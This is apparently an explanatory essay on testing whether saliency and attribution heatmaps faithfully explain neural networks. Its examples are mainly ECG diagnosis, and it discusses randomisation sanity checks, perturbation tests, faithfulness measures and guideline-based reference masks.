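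A trained network's knowledge is in its weights. If a developer replaces them with random numbers, the network's predictions become useless, and a heatmap that reflected what the network had learned should change beyond recognition. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

1. Compute the heatmap of an input with the trained network.
2. Randomise the layer nearest the output and compute the heatmap again.
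3. Randomise the next layer as well, and continue down to the input.
4. At each step, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random values and checked whether the explanation maps changed. The classifiers included Inception v3, then a standard network for recognising objects in photographs. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps however much of the network was random, so those maps can't help anyone find a fault in the network's weights.

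A second test used a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network can't have learned any real link between image and label. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the attributions when they measured similarity. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of values. The correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when signs were included, but it stayed high with absolute values, and the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of layers were randomised.

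The cause is the multiplication by the input. Take five ECG readings, one of them an R-peak, and multiply them by two unrelated sets of random slopes:

| | | | R-peak | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Random slopes A | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| Reading × A | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| Random slopes B | −0.7 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Reading × B | −0.07 | 0.18 | −0.75 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

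The Spearman correlation between the two products is −0.4, but it rises to 0.9 when their absolute values are compared. Someone who looks only at colour intensity would see the same R-peak in both, although the slopes are unrelated.

Even the plain gradient can follow the shape of the input when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a one-layer convolutional network on images, and the argument also works for a signal. Let an untrained network slide the filter (−1, 0, 1) along the signal, apply a ReLU and add up the results:

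$$f(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_{i+1} - x_{i-1})$$

Each unit is on where the signal rises and off where it falls. Increasing the reading $x_j$ raises the unit to its left and lowers the unit to its right, so the gradient at $x_j$ is 1 if only the left unit is on, −1 if only the right unit is on, and 0 if both are on or both are off. The gradient is therefore zero along a steady rise or fall and nonzero only around peaks and troughs, so the heatmap marks the turning points of the ECG even though the network has learned nothing.

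These gradients are accurate, since they are the exact slopes of the untrained network. But the pattern in an accurate map can still come from the architecture and the input, and a reader could mistake it for something the network learned.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome can also depend on how the tester draws the random weights, although Adebayo and colleagues got the same results from two different distributions. The 2021 paper also found that every method that leaves gradients unmodified during backpropagation was sensitive to randomisation.

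Arends and colleagues repeated the weight test on one of their networks for atrial fibrillation. Within three steps the correlation with the original maps had dropped for all 12 methods, and for most it ended near zero. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation declined more slowly and kept some correlation even when the whole network was random. That partly contradicts the results on images:

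| Method | Images (Adebayo and colleagues) | ECGs (Arends and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Passed | Some correlation remained |
| Grad-CAM | Passed | Near zero |
| Guided Backpropagation | Failed | Some correlation remained |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed | Near zero |

A single network is weak evidence for overturning either column, and this one is unusual because it had to recognise atrial fibrillation from the shape of a single median beat. Atrial fibrillation makes the heartbeat irregular, which one median beat can't show.

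The methods that ended near zero haven't necessarily passed the check either. If a correlation takes signs into account, a method that multiplies by the input can score near zero even when its strongest colours are still on the tallest waves, as in the five-reading example.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it depends on them in the right way. Flipping the sign of every attribution from a method that passes would flip both the original map and the randomised one. The correlation between them would be unchanged, so the method would pass with the same score while showing the opposite of what it should.

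### Retraining from a new random start

Two networks with the same architecture and training data end up with different weights if their initial random weights differ. If both recognise bundle branch block equally well, one might hope for similar heatmaps, particularly if researchers want to use the maps to discover new signs of a disease.

Arends and colleagues compared the maps of the ten networks trained for each label. Most methods had an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest, at 0.29, and SmoothGrad the highest, at 0.82. Grad-CAM's results varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Correlations differed less between labels, with averages over all methods from 0.54 to 0.62. Even for normal rhythm, where they expected only a few segments to matter, the average was 0.57.

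Arends and colleagues count low consistency against the methods, on the principle that networks which compute the same function should get the same attributions. But that principle applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input. Ten networks with similar accuracy may work differently, for example by relying on different leads, and an accurate method should then give them different maps. They acknowledge that different starts can produce different, equally valid internal representations.

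High consistency doesn't prove that a method is good either. A method that ignored the network and returned the ECG itself as the heatmap would score a perfect 1. The seed test still helps researchers decide how far to generalise. If heatmaps differ between ten equally good networks, a researcher who has trained only one shouldn't present its heatmap as a finding about the disease.

### Perturbing the readings ranked highest

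Both tests so far compare heatmaps with other heatmaps, whereas a perturbation test checks them against the network's behaviour. It damages the readings that a heatmap ranks highest, runs the network again and measures how much performance drops. If the network relies on those readings, performance should fall quickly. The sign-flipped method from the randomisation test can do badly on this test if readings are ranked from most positive to most negative. If they are ranked by absolute value, flipping the signs makes no difference.

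Arends and colleagues did rank by absolute value. In 30 steps of 1% each, they replaced the top-ranked readings with values interpolated from their neighbours plus a little random noise. After 30% of the input had been replaced, the results were:

| Method used to choose the readings | AUROC (approximate) |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 |
| Saliency, gradient times input, DeepSHAP | 0.65 |
| Most other methods | 0.75 |
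| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

Damaging the readings that SmoothGrad ranked highest reduced the networks' performance to chance, but performance fell very little when Grad-CAM's ranking was used instead, even though nearly a third of the input was damaged. This is strong evidence that the parts Grad-CAM ranked highest were not the ones these networks depended on most.

A damaged ECG may look unlike anything in the training data, so a network can fail on it even if the damaged readings weren't important. Arends and colleagues interpolated readings rather than removing them outright because this leaks less information about the correct label, but the noise they added can leave a jagged trace. The pattern of damage also differs between explanation methods. Grad-CAM's coarse maps tend to select long unbroken stretches, while speckled maps spread the damage widely. A useful control is to damage the same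 number of randomly chosen readings, in stretches of the same length, and see how far the AUROC falls.

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, which avoids testing a network on inputs unlike its training data by retraining it on the damaged data. However, the retrained network is different from the one the heatmaps explained.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two leads carry the same information and the network can use either, damaging one may hardly change the score, so a heatmap that correctly highlighted that lead would look wrong.

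### When one method wins one test and fails another

SmoothGrad had the most consistent maps and did best in the perturbation test, but it was one of the three methods whose maps kept some correlation with the originals after the network's weights were randomised. Grad-CAM's maps depended on the weights, but they highlighted readings the networks didn't need. Someone who ran only one of these tests could recommend either method, depending on which test they chose.

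SmoothGrad's high consistency and the correlation left after randomisation may have the same cause. If part of its map comes from the architecture and the shape of the beat, that part will be the same in ten separately trained networks and will also survive randomisation. The rest of the map can still depend on what the network learned.

The perturbation test may also have favoured SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad ranks readings by how sensitive the output is to them, and the test added random noise to the readings each method picked. The test did not directly measure contributions, which many of the other methods estimate.

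SmoothGrad therefore probably shows where these networks are sensitive, but some of the pattern in its maps may not come from learning, so they need to be compared with maps from untrained networks. Arends and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that attribution methods are unsuitable for critical uses such as healthcare and should serve only for exploration, with task-specific checks.

The best-ranked explanation method can also change with the network. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods on photographs and ten medical image datasets. Averaged over six measures, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but near the bottom on ViT-Base, a transformer. Grad-CAM ranked fourth on ResNet-50 and first on ViT-Base. A method that passes on someone else's network therefore has to be tested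 again on the network it will be used to explain.

### Tasks with a known answer

The tests above would be easier to interpret if researchers knew which parts of the input the network uses. They can get close by choosing a task where the relevant part is obvious. Wagner and colleagues trained networks to predict the height of a wave in each of the 12 leads. A network that predicts the height of the T wave in lead V1 should rely on that wave, and a good heatmap should highlight it.

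Wagner and colleagues trained a small and a deep architecture to predict the height of each of three waves (the P wave, the R-peak and the T wave), making six runs in total. An existing ECG analysis program supplied the correct heights. They compared saliency, Integrated Gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM, and measured whether the relevance fell in the right lead and at the right time.

For the lead, they defined *spatial specificity*:

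$$s^l = \frac{\lVert a^l_l \rVert}{\sum_{i=1}^{12} \lVert a^l_i \rVert}$$

Here $a^l_i$ is the list of attributions in lead $i$ when the heatmap explains the predicted height in lead $l$, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of the list's squared values. The value is 1 if all relevance is in lead $l$, and 1/12, or about 8%, if it is spread evenly over the 12 leads.

*Temporal specificity* is a curve rather than a single number. Wagner and colleagues took the window from 300 milliseconds before each R-peak to 500 milliseconds after it, combined the 12 leads at each moment, and averaged over beats and over the 12 predicted heights. A method passed if its curve was highest around the wave whose height the network was predicting.

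Only saliency passed in all six runs. Integrated Gradients and LRP assigned most relevance to the R-peak even when the network was predicting the height of the P wave or the T wave, and Grad-CAM behaved similarly. Integrated Gradients and LRP had the best spatial specificity in the chest leads, while saliency had the best in the limb leads, with less variation between recordings.

The "known" answer is not certain, because the network may find the information somewhere other than where that answer places it. Four of the six limb leads can be calculated from the other two. Lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I at every moment. A network could predict a height in lead III entirely from leads I and II, and an accurate heatmap would then have a spatial specificity of 0. Consistent with this, Wagner and colleagues found higher specificity in V1 and V2, which overlap least with the other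 leads.

Timing has a similar problem. A network may use the tall R-peak as a landmark to find the smaller waves, so some relevance on the R-peak can be correct, but it is less plausible that the R-peak should matter more than the wave itself. Only the four runs on P and T waves can show whether a method simply favours tall waves, because in the two R-peak runs the tall wave is the right answer.

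Wagner and colleagues also contradict themselves. They report in the text that saliency passed every time, but write in the plot caption that all the methods favour the QRS complex over the relevant wave. The claim for saliency therefore needs replication. Even if it holds, it applies to networks that predict wave heights, and networks that diagnose disease may behave differently.

Researchers can be completely certain of the answer if they write the model themselves, as with the small formulas used earlier to compare gradients and contributions. But such a model has little in common with a deep network.

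### Why faithfulness measures rank methods differently

Researchers have turned tests like these into numerical measures of faithfulness, and the measures often rank the same methods differently. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison on models that process documents, found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between some of the rankings. Two measures, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with any of the others.

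*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a new measure and compares it with existing ones. The new measure's correlation with one established measure was 0.63 when all the results were pooled, but 0.45 within a single dataset and model, where a user has to choose a method. Each comparison within a single dataset and model ranked just four methods, so some of the drop may be noise.

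One might hope that the measures are imperfect readings of the same quantity, like several cheap thermometers. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the differences go deeper. Each measure changes the input, assesses the network's response and combines the results into a score, and these choices define different quantities. They rewrote eight measures in this common form and sorted them into three groups:

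| Group | What a faithful explanation should do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Its numbers predict or track changes in the network's score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | The score changes when the highlighted parts change | Comprehensiveness |
| Retained support | The highlighted parts are enough to keep the score high, or changing the rest makes little difference | Sufficiency, insertion |

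Measures can clash even within a group. Infidelity subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input and compares the actual change in the score with the change that the attributions predict:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(\sum_i R_i I_i - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better. In the earlier example $f(x_1, x_2) = 5x_1 + 2x_2$ at the input (1, 10), the gradient is (5, 2) and the contributions are (5, 20). The gradient predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The contributions predict ten times the actual effect of changing $x_2$.

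Faithfulness correlation instead replaces some inputs completely and checks whether their attributions correlate with the resulting drop in the score. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the score by 5, and setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers it by 20. The contributions match these drops, so their correlation is 1. The gradient ranks the two inputs in the opposite order, so its correlation is −1. Each explanation gets the best possible score on one measure and a worse score on the other, because the earlier measure tests for sensitivities and faithfulness correlation tests for contributions.

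Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give conflicting results when the network can reach the same output from different features. For example, a network's score for ischaemia might rise by 0.6 if the ST segment is abnormal in V2, V3 or both, and by another 0.3 if the T wave is inverted. A recording with all three signs would score 0.9.

| Highlighted part | Score if only this part remains | Score if only this part is removed |
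|---|---|---|
| ST segment in V2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| T wave | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The ST segment is the better explanation on sufficiency because it keeps more of the score, but the T wave is better on comprehensiveness. Removing the ST segment in V2 does not change the score while V3 remains.

Kowsar and colleagues found a split of this kind on ViT-Base. Adding Grad-CAM's top-ranked pixels to an empty image quickly restored the network's confidence, but deleting them from the original image lowered confidence less than deleting the pixels chosen by a variant of Integrated Gradients. The researchers attribute this to Grad-CAM's coarse maps, which include a lot of irrelevant surroundings.

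### Choosing a measure

Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting heatmaps is correct, since each rests on its own assumptions. Shanklin and colleagues take a similar view of conflicting faithfulness measures. They recommend choosing a measure for a particular use by starting from what users will take the explanation to mean and what they will do with it, then reporting the measure and the justification for choosing it.

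Their main example is the notice American lenders must send to state the principal reasons for refusing credit. A procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo selects the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either unlisted problem would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. A notice meant to help applicants find errors in their records would therefore omit the most useful information.

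Shanklin and colleagues don't claim that this settles how to rank reasons. Measuring the effect of each change separately fails in another case, where either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, so correcting only one has no effect. They are more definite about the reference input. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so they favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified.

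The same reasoning suggests a test for an ECG heatmap meant to explain why a network reported ischaemia. A researcher could replace the ST segment with one from a healthy recording, adjusted to fit the rest of the beat, and measure how much the ischaemia score falls. This replacement suits the question better than random noise and keeps the input closer to a real ECG. If the researcher plans to add up the relevance in the ST segment, the total should predict how much the score falls, so correspondence measures are the relevant group.

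As with the choice of attribution method, the researcher should choose the measure before seeing the results.

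## Turning clinical guidelines into a reference for explanations

Even when an explanation method does well on such tests, somebody still has to judge its heatmaps. Many diagnoses have written rules, so researchers can measure how well a heatmap agrees with them instead of asking whether it looks sensible. But doctors write these rules in prose for other doctors, and a program can't compare prose with a heatmap.

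Take left bundle branch block (LBBB). The electrical signal that makes the heart contract reaches the lower chambers along two branches of conducting tissue. In LBBB the left branch fails, so the left chamber activates late. According to the guideline, the ECG then shows a QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds, a deep S wave (the downward stroke after the R-peak) in V1 and V2, and a broad, notched R wave in V5 and V6. A researcher could turn this rule into a region, a list of measurements or a concept:

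| Reference | For LBBB | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Region | The QRS complex | Does relevance fall there? |
| Feature list | QRS duration, S-wave depth and so on | Do these measurements rank highest? |
| Concept | ECGs with a wide QRS complex, and ECGs without | Does the score rise as the QRS complex gets wider? |

### From a written rule to a mask

Gumpfer and colleagues used regions, in the form of reference masks. A reference mask divides the heartbeat into moments that are decisive for a diagnosis and moments that aren't. They drew masks for four conditions:

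| Condition | Main criteria in the guideline | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Atrioventricular block | PR interval over 200 ms, in lead I or wherever the P wave is clear | Start of P wave to start of QRS |
| Ischaemia | ST segment raised or lowered in related leads, most often assessed in V1–V6 | End of QRS to start of T wave |
| Right bundle branch block | QRS over 120 ms, "M" shape in V1–V2, broad S wave in V5–V6 | QRS complex |
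| Left bundle branch block | QRS over 120 ms, deep S wave in V1–V2, broad notched R wave in V5–V6 | QRS complex |

In atrioventricular block, the signal from the upper chambers reaches the lower ones late or not at all. Gumpfer and colleagues chose the four conditions so that an explanation method couldn't succeed on all of them just by highlighting tall waves. Highlighting tall waves helps with the bundle branch blocks, where the QRS complex is decisive, but not when the relevant feature is the nearly flat PR interval or ST segment.

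The criteria come from American guidelines published in 2008 and 2009. All of these are about reading ECGs except the one for atrioventricular block, which is about pacemakers and other implanted devices. *ECG Feature Importance Rankings* (2023), a preprint comparing doctors' rules with algorithms, notes that criteria can differ slightly between reference works, so anyone who builds a mask should report which guideline and edition they used.

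Gumpfer and colleagues stretched or squeezed each heartbeat to 500 time steps so that one mask would fit every recording. Two board-certified cardiologists specified where each region starts and ends, and the team repeatedly checked these boundaries against median beats from the PTB-XL test recordings. Each mask is a row of 500 ones and zeros. The team used it to calculate coverage, the share of all positive relevance that falls on the ones.

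Researchers can reasonably adjust the boundaries to fit typical ECGs, but the masks should be final before anyone compares them with a heatmap. Otherwise, a researcher could move a boundary until a favoured method did well.

### What the masks leave out

The masks keep only one part of each criterion, its position within the beat. They don't distinguish between leads, so relevance on the ST segment counts the same in aVR as in V3. The masks for right and left bundle branch block are identical, even though the two conditions produce different shapes in the same leads.

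Adding the leads would be easy, since a mask can have 12 rows instead of one, and it would make the test stricter. If the ischaemia mask covered only the six chest leads, a random heatmap would score half as much. But this mask could also penalise accurate heatmaps, because ischaemia of the lower wall of the heart shows mainly in leads II, III and aVF, which it would exclude. Leads also record overlapping information, so a network may use one that the guideline doesn't mention. Gumpfer and colleagues left the leads out of the score and showed them in separate plots.

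The masks also ignore shape and slope. A doctor checks whether the ST segment is raised or lowered and how it slopes. A network that responded to electrical interference in that segment could score as well as one that measured the segment's height.

Duration is harder to add because it causes problems for the heatmap as well as the mask. A heatmap scores each reading separately, but duration isn't a property of any single reading. A network could measure the PR interval from its two ends alone, so an accurate heatmap might mark both ends and nothing in between. Some of the relevance at the far end could also fall just outside the mask.

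Resizing the beats removes duration from the comparison too. At 60 beats per minute, a beat lasts 1,000 milliseconds, so an abnormally long PR interval of 220 milliseconds takes up 110 of the 500 steps. At 100 beats per minute, a beat lasts 600 milliseconds, so a normal interval of 160 milliseconds takes up 133 steps and looks longer than the abnormal one. This doesn't affect the network, which receives the recording before the resizing, but nobody can check the 200-millisecond limit on the standardised beat.

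A single-beat mask can't represent some diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation. In complete atrioventricular block, the upper and lower chambers beat independently, so there is no stable PR interval to mark. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that their four conditions leave out criteria based on rhythm.

### How wide the masks are

Gumpfer and colleagues define the mask boundaries by landmarks such as "end of QRS", but the widths can be estimated from their results. They scored a heatmap of random numbers, which spreads relevance evenly over the beat, so the share of relevance inside a mask is roughly the share of the beat that the mask covers. The table converts these shares into milliseconds for a heart rate of 75 beats per minute, or 800 milliseconds per beat.

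| Mask | Random heatmap's coverage | Approximate width | Usual length of the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR interval | 34.0% | 270 ms | 120–200 ms, longer in atrioventricular block |
| ST segment | 38.1% | 305 ms | Around 100 ms |
| QRS complex | 31.9% | 255 ms | Up to about 100 ms, usually over 120 ms in bundle branch block |

The masks look too wide. Their widths add up to 104% of the beat, not counting the T wave or the pause between beats, so at least two of them must overlap.

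The ST mask seems the most generous. If it starts at the end of the QRS complex, its 305 milliseconds would also cover most of the T wave. When Gumpfer and colleagues used the ECG itself as a heatmap, 35.1% of its positive relevance fell inside the ST mask. This also suggests that the mask is wide, because the ST segment is normally almost flat. Some patients' raised ST segments may account for part of the 35.1%, so the figure doesn't establish where the mask starts and ends.

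A mask that must fit every patient needs some extra width. A QRS complex of 140 milliseconds takes up 70 steps at 60 beats per minute, but 140 steps at 120 beats per minute. A mask wide enough for the faster heart rate will include parts of neighbouring waves at the slower rate.

The extra width makes a high score easier to get. If the ST mask includes part of the T wave, a heatmap that marks the T wave gets credit for finding the ST segment. Comparing the score with chance level corrects for relevance that falls in the mask by chance, but not for counting the T wave as part of the ST segment. The extra width also makes a low score stronger evidence that a heatmap missed the ST segment. One version of LRP put only 4.6% of its relevance in the ST mask, even though the mask covers more than a third of the beat.

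Gumpfer and colleagues repeated their analysis with the mask edges moved by up to 20 steps. Even the narrowest ST mask would still cover about 30% of the beat, so the test doesn't establish how the methods would rank on a mask that fits the segment closely. A stricter test could use software to find the boundaries in each recording. This would avoid the problem of different heart rates, but the software may be less reliable on the abnormal beats that matter most. Gumpfer and colleagues warn that even finding the R-peak may be less reliable in bundle branch block.

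The width of the mask matters particularly for scores that only pass or fail each heatmap. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adapted one such score, the pointing game, in which a heatmap passes if its highest point lies in the right region. A random heatmap would pass 38% of the time against a mask covering 38% of the beat.

### Ranking measurements instead of readings

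Many older ECG programs first measure the signal, then base the diagnosis on those measurements. An explanation of such a model can rank measurements like QRS duration or T-wave height directly, and a researcher can compare the ranking with the measurements doctors use. Duration is no longer a problem because it is one of the model's inputs.

The journal version of the feature-ranking study, *ECG Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), made this comparison for three conditions, each against healthy people. SHAP and LIME agreed well with the cardiologists' rules. So did chi-squared, a simple statistical test, and the rankings built into two common models, random forests and logistic regression. Permutation methods, which shuffle one measurement between patients and measure how much worse the model performs, generally agreed poorly with the rules. Redundancy between measurements may be one reason.

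The length of the list affects what the comparison can show. According to *Multi-Class ECG Feature Importance Rankings*, a follow-up that put several diagnoses in one task, cardiologists use only the PR interval to diagnose first-degree atrioventricular block, but 7 or 14 features for other diagnoses. A researcher can count how many of seven listed features appear among the algorithm's top seven, but when the list has only one feature, the result depends entirely on that feature's rank, which a close substitute could lower.

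The most interesting result of the 2024 study was that, for LBBB, the methods consistently gave high ranks to the shape of the T wave, which clinicians don't use for this diagnosis. A plausible medical reason is that when the lower chambers activate in an abnormal order, they also recover in an abnormal order, and the T wave records the recovery.

The task may also have made the T wave more useful than it would be in a clinic. The models only had to distinguish LBBB from healthy hearts, and an abnormal T wave can be enough for that. A cardiologist also has to distinguish LBBB from ischaemia and other conditions that change the T wave, so the T wave is a less specific sign in a clinic and can be a poor guideline criterion.

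The main drawback of feature lists is that they don't apply directly to networks that read the raw ECG, because these networks have no "QRS duration" input to rank.

### Testing a network for a concept

Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) in 2018. It can measure how sensitive a network's predictions are to properties such as QRS width when the network's input is the raw signal. Wagner and colleagues used it alongside heatmaps in their ECG study, with concepts taken from expert knowledge.

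To test whether a network's LBBB score depends on QRS width, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Collect ECGs with a wide QRS complex and a comparison group without one.
2. Run both groups through the network and record the activations $h(x)$ of one of its inner layers.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from these activations. The direction $v$ at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the wide group, is the concept activation vector.
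4. For each ECG with LBBB, calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score.

If $g$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$, the effect of a small step is

$$S(x) = \nabla g\big(h(x)\big) \cdot v$$

Suppose the layer has only two units, the slopes of the LBBB score at one recording are (3, −1), and $v$ is (0.8, 0.6). Then $S(x)$ is 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8, so moving towards "wide QRS" raises the LBBB score for this recording. The TCAV score is the share of LBBB recordings for which $S(x)$ is positive. If $S(x)$ is positive for 90 out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9.

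A score of 0.9 may mean nothing on its own. The linear classifier has to work on ECGs that it wasn't trained on, because otherwise $v$ doesn't represent QRS width. The researcher also has to compare the score with the scores of directions obtained from randomly chosen groups of ECGs, because even a meaningless direction can score high. If the slopes are the same for every recording, as they are when the rest of the network is linear, $S(x)$ has the same sign everywhere and even a meaningless direction will score 0 or 1. The usual procedure repeats the test many times with different random groups and uses a statistical test to check that the concept's scores differ from those of the random directions.

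Choosing the example ECGs is also difficult. Most ECGs with a very wide QRS complex may come from patients with a bundle branch block, whose T waves will also be abnormal. The vector could then represent bundle branch block in general, and the test would show only that the LBBB score rises when an ECG looks more like LBBB. A better comparison would include ECGs whose QRS complex is wide for other reasons, such as pacing, and match the two groups on other features as far as possible.

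TCAV also measures sensitivity rather than contribution, and it doesn't show which part of the recording the network used, so it can complement a mask but not replace it.

A more direct approach is to change the width or interval itself. *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (2026) describes a system that generates "what-if" versions of an ECG with specific changes. Its premise is that common methods highlight parts of the ECG without showing how changes to the waveform affect the output. With a tool like this, a researcher could lengthen a PR interval from 180 to 220 milliseconds and see whether the score for atrioventricular block rises. They would have to check that the generated ECG hadn't changed in other ways.

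### Marking each case by hand

Heartbeats repeat, so one mask can cover thousands of them. Other medical data have no such regular layout, so experts have to mark each case.

In sleep recordings, for example, experts divide the night into 30-second epochs and assign each to wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep (N1, N2 and N3). The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's rules tie each stage to characteristic waves. N2, for instance, has sleep spindles (bursts of brain waves at 11–16 cycles per second) and K-complexes (single large waves lasting more than half a second). Both can occur anywhere in an epoch, so a fixed mask would be useless.

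In *Automated sleep stage scoring employing a reasoning mechanism*, Horie, Ota and colleagues (2022) had an expert mark seven kinds of characteristic signs in three recordings, in half-second steps. They checked whether their network, Sleep-CAM, gave high values to the marked stretches. It often did for five kinds, including spindles in N2 and the slow delta waves of N3. But it often failed to highlight K-complexes, which Horie and colleagues consider as important as spindles, and it gave low values to arousals, which are sudden shifts towards lighter sleep.

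Sleep-CAM's heatmap is part of how the network reaches a decision, whereas explanation methods are usually applied to a finished network. The network calculates a value for each stage at each moment, averages these values over the epoch and bases its choice on the averages. The missing K-complexes are therefore more likely to reflect how the network works than a faulty explanation. Horie and colleagues suggest that Sleep-CAM can't measure how long a wave lasts, which experts use to tell K-complexes from delta waves.

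Even so, Sleep-CAM agreed with the expert's stages in 86.9% of epochs, compared with 82.0% agreement between experts in an earlier study. Sleep-CAM was therefore accurate while making little use of one of the main signs of N2, which weakens the argument that Gumpfer and colleagues base on the accuracy of their ECG networks.

Sleep-CAM also gave high values to some stretches where the expert had marked nothing. Horie and colleagues suspect that in REM sleep without eye movements, the network was using low muscle tension. The sleep rules list low muscle tension as a sign of REM sleep, but it wasn't one of the seven kinds the expert marked. If Horie and colleagues are right, the network seemed to depart from the rules only because the reference was incomplete.

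Experts can't mark everything in the rules, either. Stage N1 is partly defined by the absence of certain waves, which an expert can't mark. The waves of relaxed wakefulness have disappeared, and spindles or K-complexes have not yet appeared. Marking by hand is also slow, which limits the number of cases. Only one expert marked the three recordings, so we can't tell how far another expert would have agreed.

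*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) addressed that last problem. Saporta and colleagues compared seven explanation methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. They also had other radiologists mark the same images to see how well a human would score against the outlines. Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for abnormalities that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

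The human score matters because experts never agree perfectly on where an abnormality ends. A heatmap that overlaps a radiologist's outline by 60% looks poor if radiologists' outlines overlap each other by 90%, but good if they overlap by 65%. Gumpfer and colleagues had two cardiologists set the ECG boundaries, but they don't report how closely the two agreed before settling on a mask.

Some images allow a compromise between a fixed mask and individual outlines. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, often first at the top and bottom of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A researcher can locate the disc in each photograph, divide it into sectors and add up the relevance in each one. Experts then don't have to outline the damage in every eye, but the sectors also include healthy tissue. A sector might also receive high relevance because of how one clinic lights or frames its photographs,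 so the researcher should repeat the comparison on photographs from other clinics.

### Valid signs that no guideline lists

The main objection to all these references is that guidelines are incomplete. They list signs that doctors can reliably recognise by eye, and a network may find others that are just as valid. In 2019, for example, Attia and colleagues trained a network to identify patients with atrial fibrillation from ECGs recorded while their rhythm was normal. Doctors have no standard criterion for that task, so they have nothing to base a mask on.

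The objection also applies to familiar diagnoses such as LBBB. Suppose a network takes 60% of its evidence for LBBB from the QRS complex and 40% from the T wave. A perfectly accurate heatmap would have a coverage of 60%, while a method that always marked the tallest wave could reach 100% and misrepresent the network. An incomplete guideline can therefore make a worse explanation method look better than an accurate one. Gumpfer and colleagues accept that scoring against their masks may underrate methods that capture more complex or widely spread patterns.

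For this reason, relevance outside the mask shouldn't automatically count as an error. But the guideline is still useful, because if any unexpected pattern could pass as a new medical discovery, no heatmap could ever count against a network. The people who want to use the network should have to explain any departure from the guideline.

They could start by checking whether the pattern appears with several explanation methods that work in different ways. Agreement between methods isn't enough, because Gumpfer and colleagues point out that when all methods highlight a region outside the guideline, their framework can't distinguish a bias shared by the methods from a shortcut in the network. Changing the signal can distinguish the two. If replacing the T wave with a normal one lowers the LBBB score, they could then test whether the T wave still helps the network tell LBBB patients apart from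 patients with ischaemia, rather than from people with healthy hearts.

A reference can also build in this uncertainty from the start by using more than two levels. For LBBB, cardiologists could mark the QRS complex as decisive, the ST segment and T wave as plausible because the block affects them too, and the P wave as having no known connection. Relevance on the T wave would then count as weaker agreement, while relevance on the P wave would be a reason to investigate.

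## Combining heatmaps across a dataset

A reference mask describes one standard heartbeat, but there is one heatmap per recording in a test set, with beats at different times and relevance on different scales. To compare the heatmaps with the mask, a researcher has to choose the recordings, align their beats, put the relevance on a common scale and decide what to do with negative values. Each step can erase a pattern that the individual heatmaps share or create one that none of them has.

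### Choosing the cases

Gumpfer and colleagues used only true positives, which are recordings that the network correctly classified as coming from patients with the condition. This suits a comparison with a guideline, which describes where a disease shows when it is present. In a patient without ischaemia, the ST segment may contain nothing for a heatmap to highlight.

But true positives can be a minority of the recordings that a network flags. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 patients have the condition, and the network recognises 90% of them and clears 90% of the rest, which is within the range for these four networks. It flags 45 patients correctly and 95 wrongly, so an analysis of only true positives leaves out about two thirds of the flagged recordings. If electrical interference causes most of the false alarms, the combined heatmap can still look perfect. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that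 leaving out patients without the condition limits the kinds of faulty reasoning they can detect.

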